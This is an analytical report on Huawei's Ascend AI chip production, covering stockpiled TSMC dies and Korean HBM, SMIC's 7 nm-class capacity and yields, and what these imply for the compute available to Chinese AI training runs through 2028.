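# Huawei Ascend Production and Roadmap as a Limit on Chinese AI Training Runs Through 2028

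## From silicon wafer to training run: the quantities involved

Ascend is a line of AI accelerators from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and electronics company. An accelerator is a processor specialised for the multiplications and additions that make up nearly all of the work in training and running a large AI model. The American company Nvidia leads the world market, but since 2022 the United States has restricted which accelerators Nvidia may sell to China. Ascend is the main Chinese alternative. Huawei launched the first Ascend chips in 2018 and 2019. The products that matter for training today are the later 910B, 910C and 950.

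A training run is the computation that produces a model. The developer feeds data through the model in batches and adjusts its parameters after each one, using thousands of accelerators for weeks or months. Researchers measure the size of a run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Converting a factory's output into FLOP takes several steps, with some waste at each. A wafer becomes dies, dies and memory become packages, packages become a cluster, and the cluster spends some of its time on the run.

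### Who makes what, and which controls apply

A chip factory prints the same circuit many times on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, and cuts the wafer into dies. The compute dies (or logic dies) do the arithmetic. They are of little use without fast memory, and leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of memory dies that sits right beside the compute die. According to a 2026 analysis of Huawei's chip output by the research group Epoch AI, an assembly firm mounts the compute dies and HBM on an interposer, usually a slab of silicon with dense copper wiring, which carries data between them through thousands of tiny connections. The finished product is called a package, or unit. Huawei puts the units into servers and links the servers into clusters.

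Huawei designs the chips, and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes the compute dies. CXMT, the country's largest memory manufacturer, makes most of the HBM, and XMC makes a much smaller share. Packaging firms such as JCET and Tongfu assemble the parts. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) found that these firms were also building capacity to stack CXMT's memory dies into HBM. This all-Chinese supply chain is still young, and many of the Ascend chips now in use contain Korean memory and compute dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes Nvidia's chips.

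US export controls weigh on these steps unevenly. They hit the compute die twice. TSMC may not make advanced chips for Huawei, and Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, gave that as the reason why a single Huawei chip lags behind Nvidia's, China Daily reported in 2025. SMIC, for its part, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuit with extreme-ultraviolet light. It makes do with the older deep-ultraviolet kind, and Epoch AI expects this to hold it at 5 to 7 nm-class processes until at least the end of the decade. (Some capable deep-ultraviolet scanners were still reaching certain SMIC plants in September 2025, according to Patel and colleagues.)

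The US Bureau of Industry and Security announced export controls on HBM on 2 December 2024, with full compliance due by the end of that month. It also restricted some of the tools for making HBM. Yet as of September 2025 it had not put CXMT on the Entity List, the register of companies that American suppliers need a licence to serve. Packaging is the least restricted step. According to Epoch AI's inventory of die-stacking tools, the controls cover the machines that fill the vertical wiring with copper, but not most of the bonding, aligning and dicing machines.

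### The scarcest input sets the output

A package with a missing part is worth nothing, so Huawei cannot make up for a shortage of memory with extra compute dies, or the reverse. The number of finished units follows from whichever part runs out first:

*units = the smaller of (good dies ÷ dies per unit) and (good HBM stacks ÷ stacks per unit) × packaging yield*

Huawei's *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that each 910C uses two compute dies and eight memory stacks. If Huawei had one million good dies and two million good stacks, it would have enough dies for 500,000 units but enough stacks for only 250,000. If one in five assemblies then failed, Huawei would have 200,000 working units, with half the dies left over.

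In September 2025, Patel and colleagues forecast about two million domestic HBM stacks for 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. At the time, they thought Chinese factories could supply compute dies for more than five million. Under those conditions, each additional wafer of working HBM would considerably increase the number of finished chips, but additional SMIC wafers would not.

A forecast of Ascend production can look up to twice as large in dies as in units, because the 910B has one compute die and the 910C has two. SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei had obtained 2.9 million dies from TSMC, enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs, or 1.85 million units in total. The same dies would make 2.9 million units if they all went into 910Bs, or 1.45 million if they all went into 910Cs.

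Published figures omit packaging yield more often than any other factor. Patel and colleagues count 13 million foreign HBM stacks as enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, which is 13 million divided by eight stacks per chip. If 80% of packages work, as Epoch AI assumes, the same stacks make 1.3 million.

The formula also needs a separate calculation for each product, because their memory is not interchangeable. According to Epoch AI, most of the foreign stockpile is older 16 GB stacks that suit the 910C. The 950 series does not use them. Huawei sells the 950 in two variants with the same compute dies: the 950PR, for reading prompts and running recommendation systems, and the 950DT, for generating text and training. The 950DT has four HBM stacks, half as many as the 910C, but they are newer and faster. The 950PR probably has none. Huawei calls the 950PR's memory a low-cost HBM of its own design. Epoch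 AI infers that it is closer to LPDDR, a cheaper memory that China makes in volume, because its bandwidth is low and a purported photograph shows it too far from the compute dies to be HBM. So when HBM is scarce, Huawei can still raise its unit count by making more 950PRs, but the total would then overstate the number of chips suited to training.

### Why large dies fail more often

Dust and printing errors land on a wafer more or less at random. If a wafer has on average *D* defects per square millimetre, a die of area *A* collects *D × A* of them on average, and the chance that it collects none is:

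*yield = exp(−D × A)*

Epoch AI's example uses the Kirin 9020, a 137 mm² Huawei phone processor, and assumes that 70% of the dies work. The 70% is only illustrative, because SMIC does not publish its yields. It implies about one defect per 380 mm². At that density, only 12% of 800 mm² dies would work, because a die that size would have about two defects on average.

The same defect density gives a yield of about 18% for the 910C's dies (roughly 665 mm² each) and about 35% for the 950's (roughly 400 mm²). A wafer also has room for about 1.7 times as many of the smaller dies, so it produces 3.3 times as many good 950 dies as good 910C dies. Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei shrank the die when it came to depend on SMIC, even though a smaller die holds fewer arithmetic units. Putting two dies in a package does not compound the yield loss, because the packager can test each die before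 mounting it.

The formula is too pessimistic in one respect, because a defect in one of a chip's many cores need not ruin the die. The manufacturer can switch that core off and sell a slower chip, as Huawei appears to do with the 950DT. *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (Xu, 2025) gives the 950 series a speed of 1 PFLOPS (10¹⁵ operations per second) in the 8-bit format FP8. But Huawei lists a server with eight 950DTs at 6.43 PFLOPS, or 0.80 per chip, and a cabinet of 64 at 58.8 PFLOPS, or 0.92 per chip. Lower speed may therefore offset part of the apparent gain in yield, and a forecast that counts every 950 at 1 PFLOPS could be up to about a quarter too high.

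### From chips to FLOP

Once the chips are in a cluster, the size of a run is a product of four numbers:

*FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds*

The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula in its guidelines for developers who must report their training compute under the EU's AI Act. Utilisation, the share of peak speed that goes into useful arithmetic, is always well below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips.

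At the headline speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and 30% utilisation, 10,000 Ascend 950DT chips running for 100 days (8.64 million seconds) would perform 10⁴ × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 8.64 million, or 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Commission's rule of thumb for conventional ("dense") language models is that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or a piece of one). By that rule, 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP could train a model of 100 billion parameters on about 43 trillion tokens.

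The calculation must use the peak speed for the number format in which the developer trains. A 950DT is only about half as fast in the 16-bit formats FP16 and BF16 as in FP8, so the same cluster would perform about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in BF16 over the same 100 days. The Commission tells developers to count every operation the same, regardless of precision. Switching to FP8 therefore nearly doubles the official size of a run on the same chips, provided that utilisation does not fall.

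### Counting in H100-equivalents

Most forecasters add up different chips in units of Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI divides a chip's FP8 speed by the H100's 1,979 TFLOP/s (a TFLOP/s is 10¹² operations per second), so the 950, at 1,000 TFLOP/s, counts as about 0.5 H100-equivalents. The 910C has no native FP8, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 in FP16. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) gives 752 TFLOP/s for the 910C and 989 for the H100, a ratio of 0.76. Xu's figure of up to 300 PFLOPS for a system of 384 910Cs implies a slightly higher ratio of 0.79.

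| Chip | Compute dies | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Peak, 16-bit | Peak, FP8 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | 1 | 64 GB | 1.6 TB/s | 376 TFLOP/s | none | 0.38 |
| Ascend 910C | 2 | 128 GB | 3.2 TB/s | 752 TFLOP/s | none | 0.76 |
| Ascend 950PR | 2 | 128 GB | 1.6 TB/s | about half of FP8 | 1,000 TFLOP/s | 0.51 |
| Ascend 950DT | 2 | 96 or 144 GB | 4.0 TB/s | about half of FP8 | 1,000 TFLOP/s | 0.51 |
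| Nvidia H100 | 1 | 80 GB | 3.3 TB/s | 989 TFLOP/s | 1,979 TFLOP/s | 1 |

The older 910C scores 50% higher than the 950. That ranking holds for developers who train in 16-bit formats. In FP8 the 950 is the faster chip, because it runs faster than it does in 16-bit formats and the 910C does not. A total in H100-equivalents that combines the two generations therefore overstates the 910C's value relative to the 950 wherever developers could train in FP8 instead.

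The measure also counts only peak arithmetic. The 950PR and the 950DT score the same, though the DT can read its memory two and a half times as fast. The measure leaves out the network, which matters more as a cluster grows because the chips in a large run must constantly exchange results. It also leaves out software. Huawei's programming layer, CANN, is years younger than Nvidia's CUDA, and developers complain that it is buggy and poorly documented. Blablová and Rahman cite tests by the Chinese developer DeepSeek that put the 910C at about 60% of an H100, well below the 76% implied by peak arithmetic.

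Huawei's engineers report that their 384-chip system, serving DeepSeek's R1 model, processed more tokens per unit of peak speed than leading software did on the H100. But they hand-tuned the system for that one model, and answering users' prompts is a different job from training. For training, it still seems safer to count an H100-equivalent of Ascend as somewhat less than an H100.

### Three meanings of "ceiling"

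A ceiling on Chinese training compute can mean different quantities. One is annual output, the number of chips the supply chain can finish in a year. The scarcest-input formula gives this number, and export controls act on it most directly. Epoch AI assumes five months between the start of a wafer and the finished chip, so wafers started after July mostly become the next year's accelerators.

Another quantity is the installed stock, which is every unit made so far that is still running. It can grow even in a year when production falls. Patel and colleagues count 507,000 Ascend units for 2024 and 805,000 for 2025, and Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million. The three years total about 2.8 million units, nearly twice the 2026 estimate alone.

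The most capable model is limited by a smaller quantity than either of these, the compute that one developer can put into a single run. In July 2025, Blablová and Rahman estimated that the Ascend supply then planned for the year could in theory perform 10²⁸ operations annually. They added that dozens of Chinese developers share these chips, that much of the capacity goes to serving users, and that large Ascend clusters have had poor utilisation. If one developer obtained a tenth of the chips and trained on them for 100 days at 30% utilisation, the run would use about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the theoretical annual total.

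Those three assumptions have little to do with chipmaking. A government could concentrate the chips among fewer organizations, and a developer can rent chips it does not own. TechNode's *Huawei sets commercial launch dates for Ascend 950 AI cluster cloud service* (2026) reports that Huawei Cloud scheduled its rental service for Ascend 950 clusters to open in China on 30 September 2026 and abroad on 30 November.

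## The stockpile of TSMC-made dies and Korean memory

The foreign parts in Ascend chips come mostly from two stockpiles. Huawei obtained about 2.9 million compute dies from TSMC in breach of US export controls, and Chinese buyers imported 13 million HBM stacks, mostly from Samsung, before controls on that memory took effect. Both stockpiles are finite, so past output is a poor guide to future output unless one knows how much of each is left.

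### How Huawei got dies from TSMC

Huawei bought openly from TSMC until 2020. It planned to have TSMC make a 7 nm AI accelerator that year, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a March 2025 study by the Washington think tank CSIS. The first Trump administration then tightened its restrictions on Huawei. US export law covers TSMC's chips because its factories use American equipment, so TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020.

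Huawei regained access to TSMC through Sophgo, a small Chinese chip designer with links to the cryptocurrency-mining hardware supplier Bitmain. Sophgo ordered a die identical to the one in the Ascend 910B, and the dies ended up with Huawei. A contract chipmaker manufactures the design its customer sends and need not see the finished product. American lawmakers call Sophgo a front company. Sophgo denied ever doing business with Huawei, directly or indirectly, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Halts Shipments to Chinese Firm Sophgo* (2024).

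The scheme came to light when TechInsights, a Canadian chip-analysis firm, opened a 910B and found a TSMC die inside. Taipei Times (2024) reported that the firm released its findings on 9 October 2024. Two weeks later, TSMC said it had notified the governments in Taipei and Washington. TSMC cut off Sophgo the same month. In November the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping chips of 7 nm or below to China if they could be used for AI. In January 2025 the department added Sophgo to the Entity List, which already included Huawei.

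How much TSMC should have noticed is disputed. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters that the design was plainly for AI and that TSMC should not have made it for any company headquartered in China. TSMC argues in its annual report for 2025 that a foundry sees little of what happens to its products after delivery, and may have no independent way to verify the features that decide whether controls apply. This is a weak excuse for making millions of very large AI dies for a minor company, though it might excuse a mistake over a small, ordinary chip.

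The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the offending transactions, which for TSMC could come to $1 billion or more, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025). TSMC does not seem to have paid it. In February 2026 the toolmaker Applied Materials settled for $252 million, the second-highest penalty in the history of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026). The highest was presumably still the $300 million that Seagate paid in 2023 for selling disk drives to Huawei. TSMC's annual report mentions continuing cooperation with the authorities but no penalty. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China (2025), praised the Commerce Department for "holding TSMC accountable", but he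 may have meant the shipping ban.

The affair also led to the Foundry Due Diligence Rule of January 2025. Under the rule, a chipmaker must presume that an advanced chip needs an export licence unless it has carried out certain checks, according to a 2026 letter from the Senate Banking Committee. The second Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, and in August 2026 Moolenaar was still asking BIS to confirm that the rule applied. He worried that TSMC could still send unpackaged dies to unapproved designers outside China without checks.

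BIS has since gone further by barring chipmakers from inferring a design's performance from the customer's specifications, and TSMC has reportedly paused some shipments to Chinese designers (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*). This closes much of the gap that Sophgo used. Huawei may also have had other routes to TSMC. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues believed that TSMC was still making network switches for Huawei through shell companies and had also made Huawei's data-centre processor. TSMC maintains that it has supplied nothing to Huawei since 2020.

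### Two million dies or three

Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than two million of the dies. Heim estimated nearly three million and SemiAnalysis 2.9 million, and Moolenaar has also written of "nearly three million". These figures are compatible, since the officials gave only a minimum. But their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because TSMC has not published what it shipped to Sophgo and the later figures may partly repeat the earlier ones.

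CSIS's industry sources said that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging. Each 910C uses two dies, so at that rate two million dies would make 750,000 working 910Cs, and 2.9 million would make nearly 1.1 million.

Epoch AI values the wafers at roughly $500 million, which fits the reported fine of $1 billion, twice that value. The dies would have cost Huawei about $170 each, or $340 for the pair in a 910C. For comparison, Epoch AI assumes a price of around $20,000 for a finished 950DT. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Heim put the dies' combined computing power at about a million H100s. Using peak arithmetic performance, 2.9 million dies at 0.38 H100-equivalents each give a similar total of 1.1 million, but only if every package works. With CSIS's figure of 75% working packages, the total is closer to 830,000.

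### Thirteen million stacks of memory

Huawei didn't need a disguised chip design to get memory, because the United States had no country-wide ban on selling HBM to China until December 2024. The industry also knew a ban was coming. CSIS reports that the plan leaked to Bloomberg in August, four months before BIS announced it, and criticizes the government for losing the element of surprise.

Patel and colleagues write that Samsung had failed to win a place in the supply chain for Western accelerators, so it sold its HBM to Chinese customers, who passed it on to Huawei. They count 11.4 million stacks that Samsung supplied directly, seven million of them in the month between the announcement of the controls and the compliance deadline. Other suppliers and routes bring the total to 13 million.

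The 13 million imported memory stacks would be enough for 1.6 million 910Cs, at eight stacks each, if no package failed. The seven million from the last month alone would be enough for 875,000, more than all the Ascends Huawei made in 2025. Patel and colleagues forecast that Chinese factories will make two million stacks in 2026. At that rate, the factories would need six and a half years to match the imports.

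Both the 910B and the 910C use four memory stacks for each compute die, so the 2.9 million TSMC dies need 11.6 million stacks. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei got 80% of the imported memory, or 10.4 million stacks. On that assumption, Huawei had slightly too little memory for its TSMC dies alone, and every die that SMIC made for the 910 series added to the surplus of dies.

### Foreign parts inside the 910C

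These quantities are estimates, but there is physical evidence that Huawei used both TSMC dies and Korean memory. TechInsights (2025) announced in August 2025 that it had completed its first analyses of the 910C. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights examined multiple samples, concluded that TSMC made the compute dies, and found components from Samsung and SK Hynix. The HBM was of an older generation, as expected for memory bought in 2024.

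According to Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C*, TSMC replied that the die appeared to be the one TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, not a newer product. If so, Huawei was using old stock rather than a new supply. But a handful of samples is too few to show what share of 910Cs contain TSMC dies. Patel and colleagues' production figures for 2024 and 2025 include dies from both TSMC and SMIC.

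### What was left at the start of 2026

Epoch AI estimates the remaining memory by subtracting what Huawei had already used. It counts four 16 GB stacks for each 910B and eight for each 910C, and it assumes that one package in five fails and that the memory in failed packages is lost.

| Step | HBM stacks (millions) |
|---|---|
| Stacks that reached China before the controls | 13.0 |
| Huawei's 80% share | 10.4 |
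| Used in 300,000 working 910Bs | −1.2 |
| Used in 610,000 working 910Cs | −4.9 |
| Lost in failed packages | −1.5 |
| Left entering 2026 | 2.8 |

At eight stacks per chip and the same packaging yield, 2.8 million stacks are enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI raises this to 430,000 because it thinks memory smuggled in 2025 went into that year's chips, leaving about 150,000 more chips' worth in the stockpile. It calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative.

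The 280,000 estimate is also sensitive to its assumptions, because it is a fairly small difference between two large numbers. It falls to 215,000 with CSIS's 75% packaging yield instead of 80%. It falls to 150,000 if Huawei got 70% of the imported stacks, and rises to 410,000 if Huawei got 90%.

Epoch AI starts from 13 million stacks, which it treats as a stock from which Huawei drew in late 2024 and 2025. But Patel and colleagues describe them as everything that China had procured, which could include memory that went into chips earlier in 2024. If all 1.3 million Ascends that they count for 2024 and 2025 drew on the same 13 million stacks, Epoch AI's other assumptions imply that Huawei entered 2026 with enough memory for fewer than 60,000 910Cs. This would fit Patel and colleagues' September 2025 expectation that China would run out of foreign HBM by the end of that year.

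They expected the TSMC dies to last somewhat longer, running out within nine months, by about June 2026. Huawei does not publish its inventory, so any check on that forecast is rough. If Huawei had used only TSMC dies for the units it made in 2024 and 2025, it would have needed about 2.5 million of them at an 80% packaging yield, leaving some 400,000. The 430,000 910Cs that Epoch AI expects in 2026 would take another 1.1 million. On these figures, SMIC would have to make at least 600,000 dies for the 910 series from 2024 through 2026.

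If SMIC made many more than that, some TSMC dies may still be unused. In Epoch AI's model, the stockpile is used up in 2026. The difference matters little now. The 950 uses a smaller compute die of a different design, so leftover TSMC dies are useful only in 910-series chips, and Huawei can finish those only until the stockpiled Korean memory runs out.

### Why the stockpile makes growth look faster

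Ascend output grew by 59% between 2024 and 2025, by Patel and colleagues' count. Much of that growth came from Huawei drawing down its stockpile of TSMC-made dies and Korean memory faster, rather than from Chinese factories making more chips. The 2025 total was about 650,000 910Cs and 150,000 910Bs. Allowing for one package in five failing, those chips took more than seven million HBM stacks. Repeating that output with only domestic memory would take more than three and a half times the two million stacks that Chinese factories are forecast to make in 2026.

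Epoch AI's median estimate is that Ascend production will nearly double in 2026, from 800,000 units to 1.5 million, but half of the new total is the 950PR, which probably has no HBM. The number of Ascends with HBM, the type that suits training, would fall from 800,000 to 750,000. Only about 240,000 of those use Chinese HBM, and the rest depend on the stockpile or on smuggling. The 240,000 figure is therefore a better starting point than either total for estimating what China could keep making without foreign memory.

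The chips already built still count towards the installed stock. At Epoch AI's packaging yield, Huawei's 10.4 million memory stacks are enough for just over a million 910Cs, or about 790,000 H100-equivalents. A forecast should include this large one-time addition as a fixed amount rather than as part of a growth rate.

Once the stockpile is gone, the number of Ascends produced will instead understate the growth in Chinese HBM production. If Huawei's suppliers doubled their HBM output in 2027, Huawei could build about 480,000 Ascends with Chinese memory. Without new smuggling, the total number of HBM-equipped chips would still fall by more than a third from the 2026 level.

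## SMIC's 7 nm-class factories: capacity, yield and Huawei's own plants

Once Huawei has used up its TSMC-made dies, every new Ascend will need compute dies from a Chinese factory. For now that means SMIC, which makes nearly all of China's 7 nm-class chips. The number of Ascend dies it can supply depends on how many wafers it starts, how many of those go to Ascend, and how many of the dies work. SMIC publishes none of these figures, and outside estimates of its capacity differ by more than a factor of two.

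### Printing fine lines with older machines

SMIC's deep-ultraviolet lithography machines can print lines roughly 80 nm apart in one exposure, but the finest wires in its newest process are only 32.5 nm apart. SMIC reaches this spacing by multi-patterning. It prints widely spaced ridges, coats them with a thin film, and etches the film away everywhere except on the sides of the ridges. When it removes the ridges, two lines remain for each one, which halves the spacing. Repeating the process with those lines as the ridges halves the spacing again.

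In *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (2026), the STEEL Team (SemiAnalysis's teardown laboratory), Ahmad and Wagner inferred these steps from cross-sections of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor. The thin silicon fins in the chip's transistors seem to start as a printed pattern with 128 nm spacing and end up 32 nm apart after two rounds.

Each round of patterning adds etching and coating steps, and many layers need extra masks, the plates that carry the pattern. SMIC must align every pattern with the ones below it, and a small misalignment can ruin a die. The extra steps also take up machine time, so the same equipment finishes fewer wafers. TSMC, which has extreme-ultraviolet machines, reaches nearly the same density in its N6 process without quadruple patterning in the wiring.

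SMIC calls its successive 7 nm-class processes N+1, N+2 and so on. The usual measure of progress between them is transistor density, in millions per square millimetre.

| Process | Density | Closest TSMC process | Huawei chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| N+2 | about 93 | none given | Kirin 9020, SMIC-made Ascend 910C dies |
| N+3 | 113.4 | N6 (107.7) | Kirin 9030, Ascend 950 and 960 |
| N+4 | 137.8 (projected) | N5 | probably Ascend 970 |

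The N+2 figure is calculated from its cell dimensions, using the same formula as the other two. For N+4, STEEL Team and colleagues project the density SMIC could reach by shrinking the cells again. That would probably require quadruple patterning on more of the wiring layers, making N+4 harder to reach than N+3 was. They also sketch an N+5 at 163.6, with the power wiring moved to the back of the wafer, but Epoch AI considers N+4 the most advanced process that an Ascend could use in 2028. A fifth more transistors per square millimetre is a small gain for three years' work, so faster Ascends will mostly need more silicon.

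Multi-patterning probably also contributes to SMIC's long production cycle. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports JP Morgan's estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from wafer start to finished package, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC. At 20,000 wafer starts a month, SMIC would have 160,000 unfinished wafers, compared with 60,000 at TSMC. A factory that opens this December would supply no chips until next August. The delay must also slow improvement, because engineers wait longer to see whether a process change worked.

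### Reported yields

Reports of the 910C's yield in early 2025 ranged from 20% to 40%. The Financial Times reported a yield of nearly 40%, high enough to make the Ascend line profitable for the first time, according to Tsai and Li's *Huawei Ascend 910C reportedly hits 40% yield, turns profitable*. Huawei was aiming for 60%. CSIS's industry sources said the report was wrong and that only about 16 of the 80 dies on each wafer were fully functional, a yield of 20%. In May, the bank Mizuho estimated about 30%, according to TechNode's *Huawei to ship 700,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 despite yield challenges* (2025).

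CSIS suggests that the Financial Times's sources may have counted dies that work at reduced performance, which would explain the gap between the 20% and 40% yield estimates for the 910C. The lower estimate fits better with CSIS's report that 50 to 70% of SMIC's phone processors work. If both products have the same defect density, a 20% yield on the 910C's 665 mm² die implies a yield of about 72% on a 137 mm² phone processor, just above that range, while a 40% yield implies 83%. This is a rough check, and the 20% estimate and the phone processor range come from the same CSIS study.

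For comparison, Nvidia had a defect-free yield of about 41.5% when it moved its processors to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2020, according to CSIS. SMIC's yields have probably risen since, as it has had more time and wafers to learn from. But the 950 uses N+3, which has more patterning steps than the 910C's N+2, so improvements on the older process may not fully carry over.

### What 20,000 wafers a month can make

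The number of dies that fit on a round wafer of diameter *d* is approximately:

*dies per wafer = πd² ÷ 4A − πd ÷ √(2A)*

The first term is the wafer's area divided by the area *A* of one die. The second subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge. For a 300 mm wafer, this gives 80 dies for the 910C, at 665 mm² each, or 143 for the 950, at 400 mm² each.

The next step uses two assumed defect densities, shown in the table below. The higher one, 0.26 defects per square centimetre, comes from Epoch AI's phone-processor example. The lower one, 0.14, would give the 910C's die the 40% yield that the Financial Times reported. Applying either value to the 950 assumes that N+3 has the same defect density as N+2.

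| Assumed defects per cm² | Chip | Yield | Good dies a month | Chips a year, before packaging losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 910C | 18% | 280,000 | 1.7 million |
| 0.26 | 950 | 35% | 1.0 million | 6 million |
| 0.14 | 910C | 40% | 640,000 | 3.8 million |
| 0.14 | 950 | 58% | 1.6 million | 9.9 million |

Die size affects chip output more than the difference between the yield estimates does. Even at the higher defect density, the same wafers make more 950s than 910Cs at the lower one. The 950 is slower in 16-bit arithmetic, but the extra chips far outweigh this. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) considers a similar strategy for China as a whole, in which SMIC doubles its wafer capacity and Huawei makes up for the older process with smaller dies and advanced packaging.

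The same arithmetic shows that one widely read estimate of how many Ascend dies Huawei could get from its wafers is too high. Patel and colleagues wrote in September 2025 that Huawei needed at most 20,000 wafers a month for "millions of Ascend die per month". That many wafers hold only 1.6 million 910C dies, which is short of two million even if every die works. They hold 2.9 million of the 950's smaller dies, and SMIC would need a 70% yield to get two million good ones.

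The claim is plausible if "month" should be "year". Production of 20,000 wafers a month would give 3.4 million good 910C dies a year at an 18% yield and 7.7 million at 40%. Patel and colleagues also write that SMIC could make tens of millions of dies a year if it gave all its capacity to Ascend. At 60,000 wafers a month, it would make 10 million 910C dies a year at the lower yield and 23 million at the higher one, so their claim is reasonable but somewhat optimistic. CSIS's own calculation, which assumes 50,000 wafers a month and a 20% yield, gives 400,000 910Cs a month before packaging losses, or 4.8 million a year.

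### How many wafers SMIC starts

In early 2025, SMIC was starting about 20,000 7 nm wafers a month and aiming for 50,000 by the end of the year, according to CSIS. Patel and colleagues estimated that its capacity at 7 nm and below would reach 45,000 a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called this estimate conservative. But in February 2026 Nikkei's sources put China's output of such chips at less than 20,000 wafers, according to Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026). If Nikkei is right, SMIC fell far short of its 2025 target.

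The estimates may differ because SemiAnalysis counts what SMIC's machines could produce, while Nikkei counts what its lines actually produce. A production line needs a full set of tools, and CSIS's sources said in December 2024 that SMIC had enough lithography machines for 85,000 wafers a month at two Shanghai plants (including 14 nm production) but lacked the American tools for etching, coating, inspection and measurement. The shortage seems to have continued. SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told analysts in early 2026 that the company had bought some key equipment in advance but might be unable to use it that year because the supporting equipment had not arrived, according to Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years*.

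The investment bank UBS gives figures for a broader category, processes of about 28 nm and below: 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month for 2025 and 50,000 to 60,000 or more for 2026. Tom's Hardware reads these as totals, which would leave much less than 45,000 for SMIC's 7 nm lines. But UBS describes them as "capacity expansion" and also reports a Chinese target of 150,000 to 160,000 by the end of 2027, which seems more plausible if the earlier figures are the capacity added each year. In that case, UBS's estimate does not contradict SemiAnalysis's.

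Nikkei reports a much larger national goal of 100,000 wafers a month within one to two years, and some of its sources mention another 500,000 by 2030, according to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). Part of the growth is meant to come from Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker. STEEL Team and colleagues write that SMIC is licensing N+2 and N+3 to Hua Hong because the government told it to. heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* puts Hua Hong's expected output at several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. With an eight-month cycle, those wafers would become finished accelerators in the second half of 2027.

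News from later in 2026 shows that SMIC is busy but gives little information about its 7 nm lines. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, reported that SMIC used 93.7% of its capacity in the second quarter and told customers to expect higher prices. The 93.7% covers the whole company, most of whose wafers are for older and simpler chips. In November, Zhao attributed another record quarter to AI-related demand, but Ma (2026), in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, lists the products as power-management chips, specialty memory and controllers, which data centres need but which are not accelerators.

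For 2026, then, 20,000 wafers a month is a reasonable low case and SemiAnalysis's 45,000 to 60,000 a high one.

### The wafers that go into phones

Ascend shares this capacity with the 7 nm-class chips Huawei needs for phones, laptops, servers and telecommunications equipment. Phones are the largest competing use that outsiders can estimate. A wafer has room for about 460 phone processors of 137 mm², of which about 320 would work at a 70% yield. Huawei sells tens of millions of phones a year. If it needed 30 million processors a year, an illustrative figure, making them would take about 7,800 wafers a month. That is well over a third of SMIC's capacity in the low case, but about an eighth if capacity is 60,000 wafers a month.

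Patel and colleagues found in 2025 that SMIC gave Ascend a fairly small share of its wafers, because small phone processors made more business sense when yields were poor. They argue that Huawei could easily shift more wafers to Ascend. Other Chinese phone brands, such as Oppo and Xiaomi, can still buy processors made by TSMC, so China would not run out of phones if Huawei made fewer. The 7,800 wafers in the example would supply dies for about 2.4 million 950s a year.

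Huawei has reasons not to do this, though. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* notes that demand for SMIC-made phone processors has grown since Huawei resumed selling 5G phones. Huawei also plans to develop its logic-die stacking method on phone chips before using it in an Ascend.

Huawei competes with other AI chip designers for SMIC's 7 nm-class wafers. Liang and Li (2026) say in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that this capacity constrains China more immediately than its ability to design chips. CSIS's sources said Huawei has more leverage over SMIC than any other customer, and American Affairs reports that SMIC has faced pressure to push its foreign equipment to the limit to make Huawei's most advanced designs.

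### Huawei's own factories

Huawei is also trying to reduce its dependence on SMIC. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei and its affiliates spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2024, up from almost nothing in 2022, making them the world's fourth-largest buyer. Huawei set up its own toolmaker, SiCarrier, to copy foreign machines, and SiCarrier had recently raised $2.8 billion. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues cited reports that Huawei-run factories could together produce more than SMIC by 2026.

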